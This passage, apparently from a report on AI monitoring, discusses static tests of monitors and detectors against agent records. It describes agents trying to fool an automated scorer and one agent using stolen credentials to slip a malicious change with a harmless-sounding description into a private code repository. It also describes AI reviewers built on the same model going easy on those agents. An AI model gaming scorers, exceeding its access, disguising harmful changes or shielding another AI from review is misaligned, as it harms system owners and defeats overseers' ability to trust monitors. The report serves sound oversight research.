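These are static tests, because the agents in the records were not adapting to either monitor. OpenAI found many attempts to fool the automated scorer but little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers. The same limitation applies to Hugging Face's detector. Catching agents that were mainly pursuing a test score is weaker evidence that a detector works than catching agents that had studied it and were trying to avoid it.

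The investigation also produced some evidence about attackers and defenders that share a model. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the records, and about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. The reviewer often accepted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, with a harmless-sounding description, to a private Hugging Face code repository. The first AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was.

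The investigators did not notice any reviewer lying, but they are not confident they would have. They did not compare GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer built on another company's model, so its leniency may have had nothing to do with shared weights. The agents in the records did not have to know anything about the reviewer to benefit from its leniency.
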